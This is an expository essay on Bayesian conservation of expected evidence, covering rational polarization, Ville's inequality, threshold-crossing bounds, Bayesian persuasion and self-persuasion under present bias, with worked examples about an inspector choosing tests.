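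Dorst tested whether real people drift in this way. One group of participants saw completable strings when a coin had landed heads, and another saw them when it had landed tails. After four such tasks, the first group's average credence in heads was 57.7 percent and the second group's was 36.3 percent. To check whether people were just underreacting to weak evidence, Dorst showed other participants marbles drawn from urns, evidence that was sometimes weak but never ambiguous. Those groups also drifted apart, but the gap between them was smaller by 7 to 23 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). The experiment supports Dorst's prediction about behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the drift is rational, because people who gave too little weight to failed word searches in particular would drift in the same direction.

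Dorst argues that over many searches, Haley could become nearly certain that most of the coins had landed heads, and that she could predict this at the outset. This could not happen if she expected every update to leave her at least as accurate on every question. Under that condition, she could be 90 percent sure of ending up 90 percent confident in a claim only if she were already at least 81 percent confident in it. Dorst therefore requires only that each update seem worthwhile to her on the question she cares about. In his main version, she forgets each letter string after the search, while in an alternative she forgets nothing but cares at each stage only about the current search.

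In *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critic on the forum LessWrong replies that Haley can assign credences in advance to every combination of whether there is a word and whether she finds one. The ambiguity then disappears, and conditionalizing gives the standard column of the table. Dorst would answer that this ignores her sensitivity to word-like strings, and that critics who object to the comparison assume that if people can distinguish two things at all, they can do so with certainty.

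Isaacs and Russell make no such assumption, and they still recover the law in a similar case. Someone is waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person to walk in is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks like her. She always recognizes her friend, but half the time she mistakes the stranger for her friend. Suppose she plans to become certain that it is her friend if it is, and to keep her credence at 0.5 if it is the stranger. She will sometimes misapply the plan, so her credence will average 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8.

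A more accurate plan, which allows for her mistakes, is to aim for a credence of 2/3 if it is her friend and 0 if it is a stranger. She will then end up at 2/3 with probability 3/4 and at 0 with probability 1/4, so her average credence will be 1/2. In effect, this plan conditionalizes on her guess about who has walked in. If Haley's feel for word-like strings is equally fallible, she cannot count on reaching Dorst's credences just by planning to, and the best plan available to her may obey the law.

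### Mathematical propositions

Haley's difficulty may lie in responding to her evidence rather than in recognizing it. In the blog post *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes imperfect information about one's evidence from an inadequate response to it. Someone who knows the word "planet" but fails to see that it fits P?A?ET has all the information she needs but has not worked out what follows from it.

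A coherent Bayesian gives every mathematical truth a credence of 1 and every mathematical falsehood a credence of 0. These credences never change, so the law holds trivially for them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that ordinary probability theory therefore cannot describe a mathematician who has good but inconclusive evidence for a conjecture.

*Logical Induction* (2016) replaces coherence with a standard that a computer program can meet. A logical inductor is a program that updates its credences every day while a slower process proves theorems. Its credences act as prices for bets on mathematical statements, and no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor can learn to predict a pattern long before anyone could prove its individual instances.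 For example, 0.1 is a sensible credence that a digit of π is a 7 if the digit is too remote to compute.

The theorem that replaces conservation of expected evidence is called "no expected net update". It applies to any sequence of statements that a program can generate efficiently. On day n, the inductor has a credence in the nth statement and an expectation of the credence it will have in that statement on a chosen later day. The difference between the two tends to zero as n grows. If today's credence kept falling short by some fixed amount, a trader could repeat the bookmaker's scheme by buying bets on the statements today, selling contracts that pay the inductor's later credence, and selling the bets on the later day to settle the contracts.

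The replacement is weaker than the original law because it holds only in the limit, and nothing guarantees how soon the difference between current credence and expected future credence becomes small. On any given day, a logical inductor might expect its credence in a particular statement to rise.

### Infinitely many possibilities

The inspector's tests have a handful of possible results. When a test has infinitely many, the law also needs countable additivity. This is the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of modern Bayesianism, thought coherence required probabilities to add up this way only for finite lists.

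In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined an example from the mathematician Lester Dubins. Suppose a machine prints a positive whole number. If the hypothesis H is true, it tossed a fair coin until it got heads and printed the number of tosses, so the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ. If H is false, it picked from all the positive whole numbers without favouring any. Each number must then have probability zero, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1.

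An agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in H and then reads a number. Every number she could read has a positive probability if H is true and zero probability if H is false, so any number raises her credence to 1. If she sells a bet on H for 0.5 beforehand and buys it back for 1 afterward, she is certain to lose 0.5.

Her probabilities for the individual numbers are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2. The other half of her credence belongs to the random pick and is not attached to any particular number. The proof assumed that dividing the prior among the possible results left nothing over. Countable additivity rules out the example by forbidding the random pick. *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein, 2001) treats a case of this kind as a paradox of finite additivity.

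Statisticians run into a related problem with improper priors, whose total weight is infinite. Suppose a gauge measures a component's deviation from its intended length, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one micron. A statistician who wants to assume nothing might give equal weight to every deviation from minus infinity to plus infinity. These weights are not a probability distribution, but Bayes's theorem still yields an ordinary posterior, a bell curve centred on the reading.

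Suppose the hypothesis is that the true deviation is larger in absolute value than the reading. If the true deviation is 0.5 microns, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.34, and its probability is below 1/2 for every other true deviation too. But if the reading is 0.5 microns, the posterior is 0.66, and it is above 1/2 for every possible reading. The statistician therefore knows before measuring that she will think the hypothesis more likely than not, even though it is less likely than not whatever the true deviation is.

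A proper prior prevents this because it must assign low probability to enormous deviations, so an enormous reading is probably an overestimate. Improper priors are often harmless as approximations to very wide proper ones, but the law is not guaranteed to hold for someone who takes them literally.

### Crossing a threshold with every assumption intact

In Alan Hájek's Cable Guy paradox, someone who meets all the law's conditions can still be certain that her credence will rise at some point. A repairman will arrive between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and every moment is equally likely. At 8 a.m. she has a credence of 0.5 that he will come after noon. As she waits, less of the morning remains, so this credence rises. Unless he arrives at exactly 8 a.m., which has probability zero, she will for a time think the afternoon more likely. It can then seem that she should bet on the afternoon from the start.

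The law still holds at any time she names in advance. There is a 3/4 chance that he won't have come by 10 a.m., in which case her credence in the afternoon will be 2/3. Otherwise it will be 0. The average is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. She can be certain of a rise only because its timing depends on when he arrives, and she cannot know beforehand that he is about to knock. So at 8 a.m. she has no reason to favour the afternoon.

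The inspector also has a 3/4 chance of reaching a credence of 2/3 at some point, although her expected credence never changes. She relies on the same freedom when she games her confidence. If she arranges to forget "faulty" verdicts, she raises her average to 7/12, but only by losing information that would have changed her mind. If she instead runs two weak tests because she wants to sign, her average stays at 0.5. She can remember everything, including why she chose the plan, and two "sound" verdicts would still give her just as strong a case for signing.

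## How likely a credence can be to reach a threshold

The inspector's later credences must average 0.5, which limits how likely she can be to sign. Whenever she signs, her credence is at least 0.8. If she had a 0.7 chance of signing, those cases alone would contribute at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the average, and the other cases could not lower it because no credence is below zero. No testing plan can therefore give her a chance of signing above 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

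### The limit for one experiment

The same argument works for any prior p and any higher threshold c. The expected posterior has two parts, one from results that cross the threshold and one from results that don't. The first part is at least c times the chance of crossing, and the second is at least zero. Since the two parts add up to p,

chance of crossing ≤ p / c.

This is a case of Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that cannot be negative. The chance that such a quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level.

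In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) gives the limit as a rule of thumb. You should never think your credence in something is more than 50 percent likely to double, or more than 10 percent likely to rise tenfold. In Carlsmith's example, people who put the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1 percent should be at least 90 percent sure that they will never reach 10 percent. If they suspect that the next few generations of AI systems will frighten them enough to reach it, their present credence is probably too low.

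The same rule does not hold for falls. A credence of 0.1 can have a 60 percent chance of halving if it rises to 0.175 the other 40 percent of the time. A fall in the credence in H is a rise in the credence in not-H, so the chance of falling from p to a lower value d is at most (1 − p) / (1 − d). For a fall from 0.1 to 0.05, this limit is about 0.95, which is hardly a restriction.

A plan can fall short of p/c in two ways. It can take the agent past the threshold, or it can leave her with some credence below it. Weighting both amounts by their probabilities gives an exact equation:

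c × chance of crossing = p − expected excess above c − expected credence left below c.

The inspector's plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Expected excess above 0.8 | Expected credence left below 0.8 | Chance of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak test | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two weak tests | 0 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Three weak tests | 0.015 | 0.352 | 0.167 |
| Decisive test | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best possible plan | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |

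The agent reaches the limit exactly only if every possible posterior is either 0 or c, because both losses are zero only in that case. Doerr (2018), in *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics*, notes that Markov's inequality is always strict for a quantity with three or more possible values. This rules out the plan of two weak tests, which has at least three possible posteriors. The decisive test has only two, but one of them is 1 instead of 0.8, so it also falls short of the limit. A test that passed every sound component and a quarter of the faulty ones would reach it.

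### An endless series of tests

An inspector with unlimited time might hope to get round the limit by testing until her credence reaches 0.8, however long that takes. She can't. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who examined the number-printing machine, give a short derivation. Sort the ways of crossing by the test at which the agent first reaches the threshold. Whenever she first crosses at test n, her credence at that point is at least c, so

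P(H and first crossing at n) ≥ c × P(first crossing at n).

She can cross for the first time only once, so the probabilities for different values of n can be added. The left-hand sides add up to the probability that H is true and she crosses at some point, which is at most p. Therefore

chance of ever crossing ≤ p / c.

The derivation needs countable additivity because the sum may have infinitely many terms. Without countable additivity, the number-printing machine takes an agent from 0.5 to certainty every time, although the chance of this should be at most 0.5 under the limit.

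In 1939, Jean Ville proved the general result, known as Ville's inequality, for any quantity that never goes below zero and whose expected next value is never above its present one. The upper limit on the probability of reaching the threshold is the same for unlimited attempts as for one. Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025), in *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, explain that in the worst case the quantity makes a single all-or-nothing attempt. A credence would then end at either c or 0. An agent at 0 can't try again, because no evidence can revive a hypothesis she is certain is false. To be able to make a second attempt, she has to hold back some credence from the first.

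The limit on an agent's chance of reaching a threshold depends on the fact that credence, unlike the balance of a gambler who can borrow, cannot fall below zero. If a gambler makes only fair bets, has 5 units and wants 8, his chance is at most 5/8 without borrowing. If he can owe up to 12 units, he starts 17 above his floor and needs to be 20 above it, so his chance can be as high as 17/20. Koolen and colleagues show that each extension of credit allows a fresh attempt and that these attempts increase his overall chance of success. If his credit grows without limit, he can be certain of reaching 8 units eventually.

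The limit also applies to repeated swings. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay considers someone who expects to keep moving between credences of 0.2 and 0.3. Each rise has a chance of at most 2/3 and each fall back a chance of at most 7/8, so ten round trips have a chance of at most (7/12)¹⁰, which is less than half a percent. So someone who expects to alternate between hope and gloom for the next year, with their credence changing each time, is not updating coherently.

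In *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, Aldous (2013) looks at markets where people trade contracts that pay 100 if a given candidate wins an election. The price of a contract works as a percentage probability. Suppose all the prices start below b and move without jumps, and you buy one contract on each candidate when its price reaches b. Exactly one candidate wins, so you collect 100. If the bets are fair, you must also expect to pay 100, so the expected number of candidates who ever reach b is 100/b. This is the sum of the candidates' p/c limits, each reached exactly.

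Many commentators thought an unusual number of candidates rose and fell in the race for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. Aldous compared the market's record with the formula.

| Price reached | Expected number of candidates | Observed number |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 16.6 | 6 | 9 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 10 |

The excess at low prices may be partly an artefact. Someone who sells a contract at 3 has to deposit 97 until the election, and few people will tie up that much money for so little, so low prices tend to overstate the probability. One race is a weak test of the theory, but coherent forecasts would have produced most of the surges that seemed to need a special explanation.

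### When the hypothesis is false

The inspector's employer will care less about how often she signs than about how often she signs for a faulty component. If her credence is at least c when she crosses, she gives the hypothesis a probability of at most 1 − c of being false. So at most a fraction 1 − c of her crossings can happen when it is false:

P(crossing and H false) ≤ (1 − c) × p / c.

Dividing by the probability that H is false gives

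chance of crossing if H is false ≤ p(1 − c) / (c(1 − p)).

For the inspector, this bound is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. No matter how she chooses her tests or how long she tests, a faulty component has at least a 75 percent chance of never getting her signature.

In terms of odds, the formula simplifies to the prior odds divided by the threshold odds, here 1/4. To reach 0.8 she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of at least 4, and if the hypothesis is false, she will get evidence that strong at most a quarter of the time. This limit holds even if her prior is poor, provided that she is right about how often her tests err.

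The statistician D. Kerridge published a version of this result in 1963. In *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, Fowlie (2021) extends it to hypotheses with unequal priors and states it for the true hypothesis, whose credence must sometimes fall by bad luck. Suppose a component is either sound or has one of nine possible faults, with all ten states equally likely. Whichever state is true, the chance that the inspector stops with a credence in it below 0.01 is at most 9 × 0.01/0.99, or 1 in 11. This holds for any stopping rule, even if she is trying to be misled.

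*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safeguard that would block an AI system's action if a sufficiently plausible theory of the world predicted harm from it. The safeguard fails if unlucky data make the true theory look implausible. To bound this risk, the paper applies Ville's inequality to 1 divided by the credence in the true theory. If that theory is generating the data, the expected next value of this quantity is no higher than its present value, so there is at most a 1 in 10 chance that the credence will ever fall to a tenth of its prior. The bound gives no protection if the true theory had a prior of zero.

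If a credence in a false hypothesis moves without jumps until the truth comes out, its probability of reaching the threshold equals the limit, because the credence can't pass the threshold without landing on it. If the credence can jump past the threshold, the probability can be lower than the limit. Ramdas, Grünwald, Vovk and colleagues (2022), in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, consider this gap minor in most practical uses of Ville's inequality, but it isn't minor for an inspector whose credence jumps from 0.5 to 1.

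Live sports forecasts move almost continuously. In November 2019, ESPN put the Chicago Bulls' chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers at 96.9 percent, and the Bulls lost. In *The Blown Lead Paradox*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) combine the formulas for the two teams and find that, if neither team starts above 90 percent, the eventual loser should reach 90 percent in one game out of nine. By the same calculation, the eventual loser should peak at least as high as the Bulls did in about 3 percent of games.

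They then checked ESPN's forecasts for 1,848 American football games and 8,276 basketball games. They detected no excess of collapses in football. In basketball, 6.3 percent of games had a collapse so severe that coherent forecasts would produce one in at most 5 percent of games (the 95 percent interval for the excess is 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points). Jumps between updates can't explain the excess, because jumps make high peaks rarer. ESPN's basketball forecasts must therefore have given eventual losers too high a chance of winning at some point in these games, though the error is small.

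### The gain over a decisive test

A decisive test takes the agent across the threshold whenever the hypothesis is true and never when it is false, so her chance of crossing is p. The most that gaming can add to this is

p/c − p = p(1 − c) / c.

The inspector's gain is at most 0.125. All of it comes from faulty components, because with the decisive test she already signs for every sound one. With a prior of 0.5, the gain shrinks quickly as the threshold rises.

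| Threshold | Highest possible chance of crossing | Chance with a decisive test | Largest gain | Highest chance if the component is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Gaming can raise an agent's chance of reaching a threshold c above the chance a decisive test gives her by a proportion of at most (1 − c)/c, whatever her prior. That is a quarter at a threshold of 0.8 and about 1 percent at 0.99. An agent who must be nearly certain before she can act, and who could run a decisive test, therefore gains almost nothing from choosing her evidence more cleverly. An employer worried about gaming could raise the threshold, as long as a decisive test is available.

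### When there is no decisive test

Often no decisive test is available, or the only one is to load the component until it breaks. The inspector then has to compare her plans with her other options, and the differences can be much larger. Running two weak tests instead of three raises her chance of signing by two thirds. If she could keep repeating the weak test and stop once passes outnumbered failures by two, her chance would approach the maximum of 0.625.

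A high threshold does not remove these differences. Suppose her best test is right 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent from one run to the next. One run moves her credence to 0.9 or 0.1. If she needs 0.91 to sign, one run is never enough, but two "sound" verdicts would raise her credence to 0.988, and she has a 0.41 chance of getting both. At that threshold, the best possible plan gives her only a 0.05 higher chance of signing than a decisive test does, but running her test twice instead of once raises that chance from 0 to 0.41.

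If her alternative is to run no test, her credence stays at 0.5 and she cannot sign, so her whole chance of crossing the threshold is a gain. That chance can be as high as 0.625 at a threshold of 0.8, and still as high as 0.505 at 0.99. Raising the threshold therefore gives her less reason to prefer a flawed test to a decisive one, but she still has good reason to test. By contrast, an inspector who starts at 0.9 under the original rules can already sign, so a test could only take that permission away.

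## Designing an experiment to persuade oneself

The best test for an inspector who wants to sign passes every sound component and a quarter of the faulty ones. Economists developed a general method for finding tests like this in cases where one person wants to change what another will do. The method also works for someone who wants to persuade herself, provided she sees everything the test reveals.

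### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe persuasion as a game between a sender, who chooses an experiment, and a receiver, who acts on the result. The two start with the same prior. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives the order of play:

1. The sender chooses an experiment.
2. The receiver sees which experiment he chose.
3. Chance settles whether the hypothesis is true.
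4. The experiment produces a result, with the probabilities in its description.
5. The receiver sees the result.
6. She conditionalizes on it and takes whichever action she then thinks best.

The sender chooses the experiment before anything random happens, so he knows no more about the hypothesis than the receiver does. If the receiver is indifferent between two actions, she takes the one the sender prefers.

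In their courtroom example, the sender is the prosecutor, who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The receiver is the judge, who thinks it equally bad to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. Both start with a credence of 0.3 in guilt. With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 percent of defendants.

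The prosecutor can double that figure. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and clears the rest. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminated | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cleared | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the defendants the investigation incriminates are guilty, so an incriminating result raises the judge's credence to exactly 0.5 and she convicts. She knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she convicts 60 percent of all defendants.

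As in the inspector's best plan, the only possible posteriors are 0 and the threshold. An investigation that cleared some guilty defendants, or left the judge more confident than she needed to be to convict, would produce fewer convictions than the prosecutor could get.

The investigation does not make the judge right more often. If she acquitted everyone without it, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right about 70.

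### Working back from credences to a test

By conservation of expected evidence, the posteriors an experiment can produce must average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow's central result is the converse, that for any list of posteriors and probabilities that averages to the prior, there is an experiment that produces it. A coherent Bayesian can therefore start with the credences she would like to reach and work back to a test.

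To build the test, she includes one result for each credence on the list. If she wants to reach credence x with probability t, and her prior is p, the result for x must have

probability if the hypothesis is true = x × t / p,

probability if the hypothesis is false = (1 − x) × t / (1 − p).

The probabilities in the first line add up to 1 over all the results because the values of x × t add up to p. This is the only step that needs the average to equal the prior. Multiplying the first line by p gives x × t, the probability that the result occurs and the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the second line by 1 − p gives (1 − x) × t, the probability that the result occurs and the hypothesis is false. The total probability of the result is therefore t, and dividing x × t by t gives the intended posterior, x.

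The table applies these formulas to two of the inspector's possible plans, starting from a prior of 0.5.

| Plan | Credence wanted | Chance of reaching it | Probability of the result if sound | Probability of the result if faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chance of signing | 0.8 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.25 |
| | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three possible credences | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
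| | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Anyone with access to a decisive test can produce the exact error rates the inspector wants by adding random errors to its results. She could, for example, ask a laboratory to run the decisive test and send her a one-word report. The laboratory reports "pass" for every sound component. For a faulty one, it tosses two coins and reports "pass" only if both land heads.

If no test is decisive, she can have the laboratory report the results of the best one less precisely. Suppose she starts at 0.5 confidence and wants to reach at least 0.8. The test is right 90 percent of the time, and she can run it only once. It can't take her below 0.1 or above 0.9, so her best plan is one that leaves her at either 0.1 or 0.8. The laboratory reports "pass" whenever the result is "sound", and also one time in seven when it is "faulty". This gives her a 0.57 chance of reaching 0.8,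 against 0.5 if she sees the actual result.

### Finding the best test

A sender with a different goal will want the experiment to lead to different credences. We can find them by plotting the sender's payoff against credence. If an experiment leads to one of two credences, its expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between their points on the graph. This is because the two credences, weighted by their probabilities, average to the prior. The sender therefore wants the two credences whose line is highest at the prior.

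A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph traces its concave closure, the lowest curve that never bends upward and never falls below the payoff. The string's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff any experiment can give the sender. If the string touches the graph there, he needs no experiment. Otherwise, his best experiment produces the credences at the nearest points on either side where the string touches the graph. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had already used almost the same method to study repeated games in which one player knows more than the other.

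Let the inspector's payoff be 1 if she may sign and 0 if she may not. The graph is flat at 0 up to a credence of 0.8, where it jumps to 1. The string rises in a straight line from 0 at a credence of 0 to the top of the jump, then stays level. At a credence of 0.5, the string's height is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, the same limit that Markov's inequality gave.

The shape of the graph determines how much she should want to know. The next table gives her expected payoff for four shapes, where x is her credence.

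| Payoff | Shape | No test | Test that passes a quarter of faulty components | Decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Linear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x² | Convex (bends upward) | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| √x | Concave (bends downward) | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 1 if x is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | Step | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

If the agent's payoff is proportional to her credence, no experiment is better than another, because conservation of expected evidence means that none changes her expected credence. If her payoff is convex, spreading out her possible credences raises her expected payoff, so she should want the decisive test. If it is concave, spreading them out lowers her expected payoff, so she should prefer not to test. Of the payoffs considered here, only the step function, which jumps at a threshold credence, makes a flawed test better than both a decisive test and no test.

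The sender's payoff can also rise in several steps. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender who gets 0 if the receiver's credence is below 1/3, 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 3 if it is higher. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the receiver again settles ties in the sender's favour. With no test, the sender gets 2. A decisive test gives 1.5 on average, because half the time it lowers the receiver's credence to 0 and the sender gets nothing. The best experiment moves her credence to 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, for an average of 2.5. The inspector's original weak test, which is right two times in three, does this.

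### When the sender is also the receiver

The inspector can play both parts herself, choosing the test that gives her the best chance of signing and then reading the report. It might seem that she should discount a pass, since she knows she picked the test for its leniency.

She should allow for the test's leniency, and conditionalizing already does this. Of 16 components, 8 are sound and all 8 pass, but 2 of the 8 faulty ones also pass. Since 8 of the 10 that pass are sound, her credence after a pass should be 0.8. If the test had caught every faulty component, a pass would have raised her credence to 1. Her motive makes no further difference, because she would have chosen the same test whether this component was sound or faulty. If she lowered her credence after a pass to 0.7 as a precaution, her expected credence would be 0.625 × 0.7, or about 0.44, which is below her prior of 0.5. She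 would then violate the law in the other direction, and a bookmaker could exploit her.

Suspicion would be justified if the choice of test depended on information about the component. If the supplier recommends a lenient test because it knows the component is faulty, the recommendation is evidence of the fault. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by giving the sender and receiver the same information. An inspector who chooses her own test meets this condition because she is both sender and receiver.

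One requirement of the method is that she can control each error rate separately. A test that is right 80 percent of the time for both sound and faulty components also raises her confidence to 0.8 after a pass, but she has only a 0.5 chance of getting one, because a failure lowers her confidence to 0.2 instead of 0. To get the extra 0.125 chance of a pass, she has to design a test that errs only by passing faulty components.

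She also has to know the error rates precisely, because the best test leaves no margin. If it passes 26 percent of faulty components instead of 25 percent, a pass brings her confidence to only 0.794, which is too low for her to sign.

She then has to stick to the test she chose. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who has run his best experiment never gains by adding another whose result the receiver will also see. After a failure the inspector is certain that the component is faulty, and after a pass she can sign, so she has no incentive to keep testing after either result. She could still spoil the plan out of curiosity, because the laboratory knows which passes came from the coin toss. If she asks, she will learn that one in five of her passed components is faulty.

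Finally, the receiver must see the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow relax this condition slightly. If the receiver knows which experiment the sender ran, and the sender can withhold the result but not falsify it, the possible outcomes of the game don't change, because the receiver can treat silence as bad news.

### Persuasion with hidden tests

Often the receiver doesn't know which experiments the sender has run. A drug company may have to register some trials in advance, but it can run others later and not report those that go badly. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) finds that a sender with this freedom can often do as well as one who commits to a single public experiment.

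In their example, a seller has a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer will adopt it if her credence that it is good reaches 3/4. If the seller could commit to a test and to reporting its result, he could persuade her with probability 2/3. Instead, he tests in private, and she doesn't know how many tests he can run. The number is one with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on. A good product always tests positive, and a bad one tests positive one time in five. He runs as many tests as he can and shows her a single positive result if he has one.

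If she took that result at face value, her credence would be 5/6. But she knows that the seller of a bad product may have had several tries, and that his overall chance of getting a positive result to show her is one third. A positive result therefore raises her credence only to 3/4, which is still enough. Because he used a stricter test to compensate for her suspicion, the seller succeeds with probability 2/3, as he would have with commitment.

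Dai and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion in a model where the sender first runs a public test and may then run more in secret. In their example with two steps, suppose the public test leaves the receiver's credence at 1/3, where the sender gets 2. He could then run a decisive test in secret and reveal the result only if it is good. If she suspected nothing, this would raise his payoff to 3 when the result was good and leave it at 2 otherwise. If she does suspect it, his silence lowers her credence below 1/3 and he gets 0. Dai and colleagues prove that if she is uncertain enough about how many more tests he can run, the sender cannot get the payoff he would have had with commitment.

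The problem does not arise with a single threshold, because the best public test moves the receiver's belief either to the threshold, where the sender already has all he wants, or to 0, where no further evidence can help him. The two papers also differ in how they treat unexpected disclosures. For their main result, Arieli and Stewart do not restrict what the receiver may conclude from such a disclosure, which makes it easier to deter the sender from changing his plan.

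An agent cannot persuade itself by hiding tests. A good product always passes the seller's test, so one negative result proves that a product is bad. A seller with two negatives and one positive can show the buyer only the positive, but he cannot use it to reassure himself. The same would be true of the inspector if she ran the same test on a component three times and got only one favourable result. To be persuaded by that result, she would have to forget the other two, how many tests she had run and, as with any selective forgetting, her habit of discarding bad results.

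### Persuading a later self

People forget things and change their minds about what matters, so economists sometimes treat a person at two different times as two players. The earlier self chooses what information the later self will have, and the later self decides what to do with it.

A person's present and later selves have conflicting interests when she is present-biased, meaning that she gives extra weight to whatever is happening now. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000), a person decides over time whether to consume something that may harm her later. She could learn about the harm for free, but at some credences she stops learning because what she found might lead her later self to give in to temptation.

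In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) apply the idea to confidence in one's own ability. Suppose a student has an exam next month. She values passing at 10 and avoiding the effort of studying at 4. If she studies, she is certain to pass if she is highly talented and has a 0.6 probability of passing if her talent is ordinary. If she doesn't study, she will fail.

Today, both the effort and the reward are in the future, and she thinks studying is worth it either way. When the time comes to study, the effort will be immediate and she will give the reward only half its weight, so she will study only if her chance of passing is at least 0.8. To meet that threshold, she needs a credence of at least 0.5 that she is highly talented. Her expected payoffs, as she values them today, are as follows.

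| Credence today that she is highly talented | No test | Decisive test | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

At a confidence of 0.6, she would study without taking a test. A decisive test could only discourage her, so she does best to avoid it. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain self-handicapping, in which people damage their own performance, for instance by drinking before a test, so that they learn little about their ability from a bad result. They show that this can be worthwhile for someone who is present-biased enough.

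At a credence of 0.25 that she is highly talented, she needs encouragement. A decisive test gets her to study only if she is highly talented. The best test passes every highly talented student and a third of the ordinary ones, so a pass raises her credence to exactly 0.5, and she studies with probability 0.5. The prosecutor used the same method, but here the ordinary students misled by a pass are better off by the earlier self's standards, because even they ought to study.

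*Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer, Szech and colleagues, 2022) uses the same approach to design health warnings. In one example, people would like, on reflection, to give up a product if their risk of harm is above 1/2, but because of present bias they do so only if they think it is above 2/3. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and everyone learns their exact risk, those between 1/2 and 2/3 keep consuming the product. Warning people only that their risk is above 1/2 works better. The average risk in that group is 3/4, so everyone who receives the warning gives up the product. For people without present bias, full information would be best.

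Present bias does not always justify ignorance. Liu (2022), in *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, studies a saver who doesn't know what return her savings will earn and can choose which news to follow. Full information is still best for her if she is risk-averse and her present bias is mild enough relative to that aversion. Liu also explains how the earlier self could hold the later one to her choice of news. Reading the news takes time, so the later self cannot learn more before she has to decide how much to save, and she cannot forget what she has read.

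Bénabou and Tirole also consider a person who receives either bad news about her ability or no news, and who can try to forget bad news. Her later self knows that she does this. Suppose bad news comes half the time and she forgets it half the time. She will then remember no bad news in 3/4 of cases. In 2/3 of those cases there was none, so when she remembers no bad news, her credence that there was none should be 2/3. In the remaining quarter of cases, she remembers the bad news and her credence is 0. Her average credence is 1/2, the same as her prior, as the law requires.

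Even so, most people could overestimate themselves. If 70 percent of a population receive bad news and all of them forget it, everyone will have a credence of 0.3 that they received none. This is too high for the 70 percent and too low for the rest, and the errors average to zero across the population.

Choosing what to forget after hearing the news is riskier than choosing a test beforehand. The student who starts at 0.25 could match the effect of her best test by learning how talented she is and then forgetting bad news one time in three, but she could not keep to this plan. Whenever the news was bad, she would want to forget it, because she would still want her later self to study. Her later self would know this and learn nothing from having no memory of bad news. She would stay at 0.25 and not study, even if she was highly talented. If she was, she would have studied after a decisive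 test whose result she could not forget.

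## Stopping when the evidence looks good

The inspector needed separate control over each error rate to build her best test. Suppose she has only the original weak test, which is right two times in three. She can still get the same 0.625 chance of signing if she is allowed to repeat the test as often as she likes and decide after each result whether to continue.

### The lead as a random walk

Her base-2 log-odds that the component is sound equal her lead, the number of "sound" verdicts minus the number of "faulty" ones. The lead starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 with each verdict, so it is a random walk. She may sign once it reaches 2. At each step, the lead goes up with probability 2/3 if the component is sound and 1/3 if it is faulty.

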